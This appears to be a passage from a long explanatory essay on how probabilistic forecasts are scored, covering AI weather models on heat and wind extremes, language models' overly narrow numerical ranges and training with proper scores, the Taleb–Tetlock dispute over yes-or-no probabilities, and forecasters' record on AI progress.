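In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several scores. One co-author is also the first author of the earlier study that favoured HRES. They tested HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records in 2022, starting every model from the same data.

When they scored only the observed records, HRES was generally best. On the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, it no longer beat the AI models consistently. On Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which covers every case, it was the worst of the four at longer lead times. The heat forecasts show why:

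| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecasts too many heat records and the AI models too few, so their ranking depends on how heavily the score penalizes misses relative to false alarms. Scoring only observed records leaves false alarms unpenalized, while Taggart's score penalizes them heavily. If the old record is 38°C, a forecast of 37°C followed by an observed 39°C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 39°C followed by an observed 37°C gets a penalty of 3. Both have a squared error of 4, but the score counts only the share it assigns to temperatures above 38°C, which is larger for the false alarm.

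Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted squared error into parts:

$$\text{average score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the average outcome. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. With ordinary squared error, the full-strength forecast in the example scores 25 − 20.25 + 0.25 = 5. The damped forecast has the same discrimination and no miscalibration, so it scores 4.75.

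The results for the real models were similar. Discrimination was about the same for all four, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the least informative. Most of the difference came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for HRES at longer lead times. Calibration here means that a forecast should equal the average outcome, which a single simulated future isn't meant to do.

None of the three scores is neutral for comparing single-number forecasts. One ignores false alarms, one favors models trained on squared error, and the potential CRPS doesn't penalize miscalibration that affects users of the raw forecast. Comparing ensembles, as Wessel and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because every system then issues the same kind of forecast.

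### Which temperature counts as the truth?

Even a comparison of ensembles needs a record of the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather when a forecast starts. Many other researchers use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with an older version of the centre's model. In 2022 the operational analysis contained 795,818 record-heat cases and ERA5 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

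The AI models lost most of their advantage when Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5. The European ensemble even had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the European ensemble against ERA5 but did worst against the operational analysis. Models reproduce the quirks of their training data, and the two datasets differ a lot near mountains.

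Weather station measurements can be used as a check, although both datasets already draw on them. Across 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the European ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that the heat result is real, though the advantage is smaller than in the headline figures.

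### Far beyond the record, and other kinds of weather

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles for 2022, with ERA5 as the main reference. They raised the threshold above the old record in steps, measured in standard deviations of that month's highest temperature from year to year. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better than the European ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better two standard deviations above it.

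Much of that advantage came from cases where nothing extreme happened. At two standard deviations above the record, the European ensemble forecast about eight times as many cases as occurred, and the AI models avoided most of those false alarms. Only 28 cases occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and three of the four AI models scored worse than the European ensemble on them. Avoiding false alarms matters, but the advantage doesn't mean that the AI models forecast the most extreme heat better when it occurred. For cold, all four AI models scored better than the European ensemble on the extreme cases that occurred.

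Wind was harder for the machine-learning models. Two days ahead, GenCast-mini, the smallest model, had a 29% worse threshold-weighted CRPS for record winds than the European ensemble, while the other three were 16–19% better. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four beat the ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the single-number forecasts for 2020, the rankings for temperature records could reverse depending on the reference data. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset they used. The wind result is the part of Zhang and colleagues' finding that has held up best, though it still comes from scoring only the records that occurred.

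### Good average scores with unreliable tails

The AI ensembles had well-calibrated heat tails, but a good CRPS does not guarantee this. Two studies of statistical corrections to physics-based ensembles show how a forecast can have a good CRPS and still have poorly calibrated tails.

Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two of their methods set the location and width of a curve from the European ensemble's mean and standard deviation. One used a logistic curve, which is similar to a bell curve, and the other a generalised extreme value curve, which can have a much heavier upper tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so an evaluator using that score would have picked it. But its upper tail was too light, and heavy rain occurred more often than it forecast.

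The extreme value version looked well calibrated in the tail, although it didn't pass every test. At 10 mm of rain, the p-value for severity was 0.01, and at 15 mm the p-value for the number of exceedances was 0.04. The other methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests at both thresholds. The tests assume independent cases, but rain at neighbouring stations is not independent, so they probably overstate the evidence against every method.

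*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) compares three ways of forecasting wind three days ahead at 124 British stations: a simple statistical correction, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a bell curve cut off at zero, and a more flexible network that generates samples. All three were trained on the CRPS, and all three failed tail calibration for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, so the added flexibility did not solve the problem.

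The study trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The CRPS was nearly the same from run to run, but the tails varied widely. Some of the bell-curve networks were reasonably calibrated for strong winds and others were badly wrong. Checking only the CRPS of a single network would not have shown whether its tail was reliable.

Two changes to the training target improved the tails. One adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, and the other gives extra weight to the part of the CRPS above a threshold. With the settings below, the part above 12.5 metres per second counts six times as much as the rest.

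| Method | Change to training | Average CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correction | Tail penalty | 4.8% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Simple correction | Extra weight on tail | 0.1% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Bell-curve network | Tail penalty | 0.1% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
| Bell-curve network | Extra weight on tail | 0.1% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
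| Sample-generating network | Tail penalty | 1.0% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |
| Sample-generating network | Extra weight on tail | 0.2% worse | 1% better | 49% better |

The 187% looks worse than it is, because the simple correction was well calibrated overall to begin with, and its tail calibration improved by more in absolute terms than its overall calibration worsened. Giving the tail extra weight seems better than adding the direct penalty. The extra weight removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in all three methods and barely worsened CRPS, whereas the penalty worsened CRPS more and barely helped the bell-curve network. The stated probabilities became more reliable, but neither change made forecasts of strong winds much more accurate. The threshold-weighted CRPS changed by less than half a percent with the extra weight and got worse with the penalty.

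Averages can also hide unreliable tails in general-purpose time-series models, which forecast whatever series of numbers a user supplies. As the second section described, exponential tails gave the $t_0$ model good coverage on average over 97 test sets, but the tails could still have been too heavy for some series and too light for others.

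## Are language models' stated ranges too narrow, and can training correct them?

Outcomes tend to fall outside language models' stated ranges too often, as they do with the raw European weather ensemble. On numerical forecasting questions, *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that models' 90% ranges contained only 61.5% to 79.1% of outcomes. If the errors follow a bell curve, their real spread was about 1.3 to 1.9 times the stated spread. Newer models did better, but no model reached 90%.

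Developers can widen the ranges after the model states them, or train the model with a proper score as its reward. Widening works well when new questions resemble old ones. Training has clearly improved probabilities for yes-or-no events, but there is much less evidence that it improves numerical distributions.

### Asking for more confidence barely widens the range

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten, and the models gave ranges at several confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

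One proposed explanation is that a model answers as if part of its own distribution were the whole. If that part holds a share β of the probability, a range meant to hold 99% holds only 99% of β. With β at 65%, ranges meant to hold 90%, 95% and 99% would hold 59%, 62% and 64%, close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved. But a simpler explanation, that the model gives nearly the same range whatever level the user requests, fits about as well.

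*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that language models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value.

### OpenEstimate: whole distributions against five data points

A model's ranges on trivia may be a poor guide to its ranges on harder estimates, which require combining pieces of knowledge. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) built a test of such estimates, *OPENESTIMATE*, from three public or commercial datasets on salaries, health and company finance. They randomly picked groups defined by up to three conditions and computed an average for each, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies in a given range. These averages can be checked against the data but are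 unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

For each of 178 statistics, the model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution (beta is for values between 0 and 1) and stated its parameters. The prompt asked for uncertainty about the group's average, not the much larger variation between individuals. It also warned about a common mistake with the lognormal, whose parameters are logarithms. Entering 30 for a median of $30 gives a median of about $10 trillion.

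The baseline is a simple statistical method that uses no prior knowledge, only the values for five random members of the group, such as five patients or job postings. It turns those values into a distribution for the group's average. The CRPS ratio is the model's average CRPS divided by the baseline's, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better.

| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
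|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |

Renda and colleagues summarise the models' distributions as equivalent to about five samples, which is an overestimate for two of the three datasets. The expected CRPS of a calibrated bell curve is proportional to its standard deviation, and the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the sample size. A distribution whose CRPS is r times that of the five-sample baseline is therefore equivalent to roughly 5/r² samples. By that conversion, o4-mini's distributions were equivalent to about five samples on company finance, between three and four on health, and less than one on salaries. The conversion is rough, partly because the ratio compares averages over quantities of different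 sizes, so the largest quantities count most.

The distributions were still useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with the same five samples, the result was closer to the truth than the statistician's estimate in about 70% of cases on all three datasets.

A CRPS ratio is a poor measure of whether the ranges were too narrow, because a bell curve with half the true standard deviation has an expected CRPS only 8% worse than the best possible. Renda and colleagues therefore also counted how many true values fell within a given number of standard deviations of the forecast mean. For a calibrated bell curve, 80% fall within 1.3 standard deviations. On company finance, even the best models needed about 2.5 to 3 standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values.

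The models' distributions were too narrow on company finance and health but too wide on salaries, so a single correction for all subjects would make some forecasts worse. All the models also tended to guess too high, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Widening the ranges would capture more of the true values but leave the forecasts too high.

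A well-calibrated model would also give wider distributions on the questions where its errors are larger. The models did so on the health dataset, but not reliably on the other two. Renda and colleagues tried changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning and how they asked for the distribution, including asking for five quantiles instead of parameters. None of these changes made much difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

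### Numerical questions at Metaculus

Metaculus added numerical questions to its bot tournaments in early 2025. In a 2025 write-up for Metaculus, Wilson and Bash reported that the bot team trailed the professionals by 8.7 points a question on 20 questions that season. It trailed by 23.2 on 21 questions in the second quarter and, according to Metaculus, led by 3.47 on another 21 in spring 2026. The improvement by 2026 is consistent with the bots' progress on other question types, but the large change from the first quarter of 2025 to the second suggests that such small samples are noisy.

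These scores can't show whether the bots' ranges were too narrow. Averaging the ten bots' curves also hides the width of individual forecasts, because the average is wider than a typical bot's curve whenever the bots disagree about the centre. If each bot forecast a share price with a standard deviation of $10, and their central guesses also had a standard deviation of $10, the average curve would have a standard deviation of about $14.

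According to the 2025 write-up, Metaculus left the lower and upper bounds of numerical questions out of the prompt for its own bots. Some bots, especially those running weaker models, put nearly all their probability outside the bounds. The website rejects such forecasts, so the bots were not penalized for their worst answers, and they still lost by 23.2 points. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle bounds better.

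Bots also need to turn a few percentiles into the full curve that the log score requires. The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, builds its curve from percentiles and spikes of probability on single values. Spikes suit quantities such as a central bank's interest rate, which often doesn't change. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, combines several models and draws a smooth curve through the percentile points with a method called PCHIP. That curve never falls between two rising points, so it can't imply a negative probability. Neither method adds information about the tails beyond the outermost percentile.

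### Widening the ranges afterwards

The simplest correction, *conformal prediction*, adjusts new ranges using the results of past questions. For each past question, the evaluator records how far the outcome fell outside the stated range, using a negative number if it fell inside. To get 80% coverage, the evaluator finds the distance that about 80% of those records don't exceed and moves both ends of every new range outward by that amount. Forecaster A's range for the share price runs from $87 to $113. If the true standard deviation is $40, the method would add about $38 on each side, giving B's range of $49 to $151.

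Epstein and colleagues used this method to bring coverage on their estimation questions close to every requested level. The Winkler score, a proper score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for each miss, improved by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59% for 99% ranges. The gain is larger at 99% because the score penalizes each unit of distance outside such a range 200 times as heavily as a unit of width. A similar correction also brought coverage close to 95% in most of the tests in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*.

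The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used for the correction. It covers the average over many questions, so ranges can still be too wide on some subjects and too narrow on others, as in OpenEstimate. The version Epstein and colleagues used adds the same amount to every range, so it doesn't show which answers are the least certain.

Cruder ways of widening the ranges can make forecasts worse. One bot maker quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* increased the standard deviation of the bot's bell curves and found that calibration in the tails got worse.

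### Training with five proper scores

Training could in principle teach a model when to be uncertain, which widening its ranges can't do. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability, from the same news summaries. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the eight.

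They repeated this with five proper scores: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The two Beta scores are weighted variants of the Brier score. Beta(2,8) emphasises errors among low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises errors near 50%.

All five reward honesty, but they differ in how strongly they favour one imperfect answer over another. Suppose an event happens. The log score separates answers of 2% and 10% by 1.61, and answers of 50% and 58% by 0.15. The Brier score separates the same pairs by 0.15 and 0.07. The log score therefore puts about eleven times as much weight on the first difference as on the second, and the Brier score only about twice as much. With limited training, those weights can affect what the model learns.

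The test used 965 questions that the model had not seen in training, about 28.5% of which resolved "yes". In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The ranking measure is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that didn't, so higher is better.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking |
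|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Most of the improvement came from calibration. The log score and Beta(2,8), which both heavily penalize errors at low probabilities, cut the calibration error by about 60%. Beta(8,8) cut it by only 13%, and the model trained with it wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the one trained on the spherical score.

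The differences among the better rewards are small enough to be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log reward did slightly better even on the Brier score (0.165 against 0.166), and the two tied on ranking. The gap in calibration error remained, at 0.043 for the log reward and 0.066 for the Brier reward.

A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more stable difference. The Brier-trained models' probabilities varied more with actual outcomes, while the log-trained models' probabilities had less random variation and were less prone to being too high or too low overall. Someone who can average many answers might prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging reduces random variation.

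These results come from one base model and one set of questions, and every answer was the probability of a single event. They don't show how the same rewards would affect the width of a numerical range. The asymmetries between the log score and CRPS could matter more for ranges.

### Training on numbers

The closest test of that question trains a model to write numbers digit by digit. Ordinary language-model training on the correct digits already minimises a log score, because the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its digits. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) compared this with training directly on the CRPS, using a controlled task with exact answers. The log-score version had the better CRPS, 0.2165 against 0.2197, probably because the CRPS version used only two of 9,999 possible thresholds for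 each example, which makes the training signal noisy. The 1.5% gap is too small to settle which reward is better for real forecasts.

Another approach adds the CRPS to a reward for being right. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much a change to a program will speed it up, using eight ordered ranges as the possible answers. If a forecast puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one, the CRPS part of the reward is 0.86, while a forecast at the opposite end of the scale gets 0. A right-or-wrong reward would give both forecasts 0.

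Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, score numerical forecasts of real events separately from multiple-choice ones, using a relative version of the weighted interval score. They fine-tuned GLM-4.7-Flash on its own successful forecasts in two rounds, as the training set grew from 600 to 1,000 examples, and its numerical score improved from 1.02 to 0.98. They also improved the numerical scores of two models with reinforcement learning. But the reward described in the paper is 1 if the outcome the model considered most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. It ignores how wide the distribution is, so the gains probably came more from better use of the evidence than from better judgement of uncertainty.

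A model can also produce better distributions without any training if software combines the evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a distribution based on past data where possible. The model then reads each news item separately and states what value it supports and how strongly, and a formula combines these judgments with the starting distribution. If the distribution from past data has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $40, and one article supports $120 with the same uncertainty, the result is $110 with a standard deviation of $28. Counting a second article that repeats the first would wrongly shrink the standard deviation to $23, so the software keeps only one item from each source.

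This improved a normalised CRPS for all five models tested, compared with asking the same model to read everything and give a range. The gain ranged from 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.259 to 0.258) to 0.521 for GPT-5.4-mini (0.541 to 0.020). A gain as large as GPT-5.4-mini's probably means that a few badly wrong answers dominated its original average. Some of the questions came from tests of looking up existing facts, so the improvement may not carry over fully to forecasts.

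## When is a yes-or-no probability enough?

Some decisions need only a yes-or-no probability. Yes-or-no questions are also much easier to produce than questions that ask for a numerical range, and developers have had more success improving language models' answers to them. The main critic of relying on yes-or-no probabilities is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events. He argued the point for a decade with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters.

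### Decisions with one threshold

The investor from the first section has bet against a share and cannot pay if its price passes $150. A price of $160 and a price of $1,000 ruin the investor equally, so the only useful number is the chance of passing $150. If protection costs C and ruin would cost L, buying protection makes sense when the chance of ruin is greater than C/L. For example, if it costs $2,000 to prevent a loss of $100,000, the investor should buy protection when that chance is above 2%. A puts the chance at 1 in 3.5 million and B puts it at 11%, so the investor would buy protection under B's forecast but not under A's.

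The Brier score measures how well a forecast serves people with decisions like this. Write t for a person's C/L, and suppose they buy protection whenever the reported probability q is above t. Compared with someone who could see the future, they lose (1 − t)L if the event catches them unprotected, and tL if they buy protection they didn't need. If different people's values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss as a share of L is

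$$\int_q^1(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12(1-q)^2\ \text{ if the event happens, and }\ \int_0^q t\,dt=\tfrac12\,q^2\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Both are half the Brier score, so a forecaster with a better average Brier score saves money for this population as a whole. The weak point is the assumption that t is spread evenly. It puts only 1% of the population below a t of 1%, but people who can guard cheaply against a catastrophe have a t close to 0.

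In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) accepts that some real payoffs are binary. His examples include who wins an election (though not its economic effects), whether one patient survives, and whether a particular customer buys a product.

### Plentiful questions

A yes-or-no question needs only an event and a date, and software can write hundreds from templates. Prediction markets supply many more, often with human forecasts attached. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 that had already resolved on Polymarket. By contrast, Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros had 21 numerical questions.

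A long record of simple questions can show which forecasters are more accurate. Tetlock's own tournaments, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services, covered more than 400 questions over four years. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that his team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

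In principle, yes-or-no questions can also recover a whole distribution, because an evaluator can ask about more thresholds to learn more of the curve.

### The same probability, different losses

Forecasters V and W both give a 5% chance that an insurer's flood losses will exceed $10 million next year. If that happens, V expects the loss to average $12 million and W expects $200 million. They will get the same Brier score, 0.9025 if losses exceed $10 million and 0.0025 if they don't, and scoring them on a thousand such questions would not reveal the difference. But losses above $10 million add $0.6 million to V's expected loss and $10 million to W's. If W is right and the insurer sets its premiums by V's forecast, it will charge about a seventeenth of what it needs to cover this risk.

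Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula that shows where the difference comes from. If P<sub>x</sub> is the chance that the loss exceeds x, the expected loss from outcomes above a threshold K is

$$K\,P_K+\int_K^\infty P_x\,dx .$$

The first term is the threshold multiplied by the probability of passing it, and both forecasters put that probability at 0.5. The second term adds up the probabilities of passing every higher threshold, which come to 0.1 for V and 9.5 for W. A yes-or-no question at $10 million tests only the first term.

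How much the second term matters depends on the tail. Taleb's 2019 paper compares a bell curve centred on zero with a power-law tail. For the bell curve, at a threshold with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the first term alone is less than 10% short of the expected loss, and this percentage shrinks as the threshold rises. For a power-law tail with index α, the expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term, however high the threshold. This ratio is more than seven for the index that matches the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth.

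The probability of an event and the average payoff from betting on it can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a share price has a lognormal distribution with a mean of $100, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.4. The chance of a price above $100 is 42%, and an option that pays any excess over $100 is worth $16 on average. If that standard deviation is 2 instead and the mean is unchanged, the chance falls to 16% but the option is worth $68. Taleb points to venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do. His other example is Morgan Stanley, which bet on a fall in US property prices in 2007. The bank predicted the crisis correctly but lost $10 billion, because its bet would have paid off in a mild decline but lost money in a severe one.

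### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, warned that hedging open-ended risks with yes-or-no bets can be disastrous. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, later called Tetlock's superforecasting a "masquerade". A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so records of yes-or-no forecasts stabilize quickly even when the underlying quantity varies wildly. They argue that this makes such records nearly useless for managing risk. Their main example is pandemics, whose death tolls they say have a tail index below 1. A power law with an index that low has an infinite mean, although the size of the world's population limits the real toll.

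Tetlock and his co-authors replied in 2022 that the tournaments were never designed to measure tails. The sponsor wanted better answers to geopolitical questions that would resolve soon. The question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because forecasters can't show much skill on questions that are nearly certain or hopelessly hard.

They also argued that accuracy helps people who worry about catastrophes. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters on 31%. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept, but better forecasters catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms. Precaution also requires judging which worst-case scenarios are too unlikely to act on. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening scenario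 could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

Tetlock and colleagues conceded that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. For a risk like a war between China and the United States, they would switch to full distributions and to scoring rules suited to the decision.

In 2023 Taleb and colleagues rejected the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They noted that under a power law, a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of the loss. Halving the probability raises the loss exceeded with that probability by 26% if the tail index is 3, and quadruples it if the index is ½. They also asked whether refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

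The C/L rule suggests that the difference between a 15% and a 17% forecast would rarely matter. It affects only people whose C/L lies between those figures, and they gain at most 2% of L. Tetlock and his co-authors gave a better example of a change that matters, in which a US president raises the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10% in autumn 2019. If preparation costs 3% of the damage it would prevent, the president should do nothing at 1% and prepare at 10%, for an expected gain of 7% of the damage. But this calculation requires the size of the damage, which a yes-or-no forecast doesn't include.

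Taleb's argument doesn't support scoring whole distributions either. The 2020 paper describes distributional forecasts as often uninformative, because past data rarely contain the largest events, and recommends estimating the tail index instead. But no proper score can rank forecasts of the tail index without further assumptions and many outcomes from one distribution (see the fourth section). His papers give evaluators a good reason to distrust yes-or-no records on heavy-tailed quantities, but they don't provide a practical alternative for testing a general-purpose forecaster.

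### What the disagreement turns on

Whether one probability is enough depends on whether harm grows with the size of the event, where the thresholds are, and whether enough numerical questions resolve to rank forecasters reliably.

A yes-or-no probability can be enough for one person but not for another with a stake in the same event. The investor's losses stop growing at $150, so the investor needs only one point on the curve. The broker who has to cover the rest of the bet loses another dollar a share for each dollar above that, or about $2 a share on average if B is right, and so needs the whole upper tail.

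A well-placed second threshold would quickly separate V and W. Suppose V's losses above $10 million have an exponential tail and W's have a power-law tail, with the averages given above. V then gives a 0.03% chance of a loss above $20 million, while W gives 2.4%. Recovering W's expected loss takes many more thresholds, and how many depends on the tail:

| Highest threshold asked about | Expected loss accounted for, if W's tail is exponential | If W's tail is a power law |
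|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4.1 million | $1.6 million |
| $1 billion | $9.9 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 trillion | $10.0 million | $4.8 million |

Both versions of W give a 5% chance of passing $10 million and an average excess of $200 million when that happens. With the exponential tail, yes-or-no questions at thresholds up to $1 billion recover nearly all of the expected loss above $10 million. With the power law, questions up to $1 trillion recover less than half of it. Taleb similarly notes that reproducing an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of bets. If the insurer's policies cap its losses at $1 billion, though, a short list of thresholds would be enough.

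Each numerical question also gives an evaluator more information than a yes-or-no question does. In the earlier example with standard deviations of $40 and $50, the better forecaster needs roughly a hundred numerical questions for a 95% chance of leading. With yes-or-no questions about whether the price will pass $150, the same forecaster needs about 360. With questions about whether it will pass $100, no number of questions is enough. A numerical question is therefore worth three or four of the $150 questions, but evaluators can often find far more than four times as many yes-or-no questions.

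A long list of questions may contain few independent ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions that all depend on one election. Suppose two candidates each have a 50% chance of winning, and each event has a 90% chance under one winner and 10% under the other. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who forecasts as if one candidate were sure to win averages 0.09 if that guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler does much worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If many forecasters gamble, one of them will probably top the leaderboard.

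### What an average Brier score hides

Even for truly binary events, an average score over many questions can hide the skill that matters most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. The table adds the log score to their comparison, assuming the third forecaster gives calibrated answers of 82% or 18% on the 50% questions.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average log score |
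|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.149 | 0.446 |
| Predicts every rare event perfectly, gives the base rate on the rest | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Has moderate skill on the even questions, gives the base rate on rare events | 0.099 | 0.338 |

Perfect foresight about rare events improves the Brier score only about half as much as moderate skill on questions with near-even odds. Under the log score, the two improvements are almost equal. ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty doesn't change the comparison, because it subtracts the same amount from both forecasters' scores on each question. Publishing separate averages for rare and common events would show the skill on rare events.

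Wrong resolutions also distort scores more on questions about rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 1% of resolutions are wrong, an event with a true chance of 0.1% resolves "yes" about 1.1% of the time, so under a proper scoring rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

The mix of questions can also affect the score more than the choice of forecaster. Li and colleagues tested four Claude models without access to news, on questions that resolved after mid-2025. The best had a Brier score of 0.183, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. But always giving the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216, so a forecaster who never read the questions could have achieved about half of that improvement. The largest difference between two versions of Claude was 0.009, while one of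 the models scored 0.102 on geopolitics (from only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports a similar contrast among human forecasters, with skilled forecasts improving on always answering 50% by 0.04 in sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus.

A model can also get a good Brier score by habitually giving low probabilities, without forecasting skill, if most of the events don't happen. This is probably why the simplest prompt gave the best Brier score in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024).

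Comparing forecasters with the market price avoids much of this, since the price already reflects how likely each event looked. It is also a hard test, and none of the ForecastBench entries that Dominus analysed clearly passed it. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without seeing the price, barely better than always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 when they saw the price, still less than they would have scored by copying it. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement on those questions.

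A forecaster can be useful without being more accurate than the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's produced better forecasts than the market alone.

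## What does this mean for estimates of risk from AI?

An estimate of risk from AI usually combines a forecast of when AI will become very powerful with a forecast of how likely the result is to be a disaster. We have begun to see outcomes that we can check the first forecast against. The second resolves at most once, so anyone who wants to score it has to score a substitute.

### The record on AI progress

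In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute says the participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those were about AI's results on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

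| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the combined outcome about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters. But all four depended on how fast AI would improve. If they count as one question, the ratio is closer to three.

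The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. A forecaster who expected fast change everywhere would therefore have been more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change.

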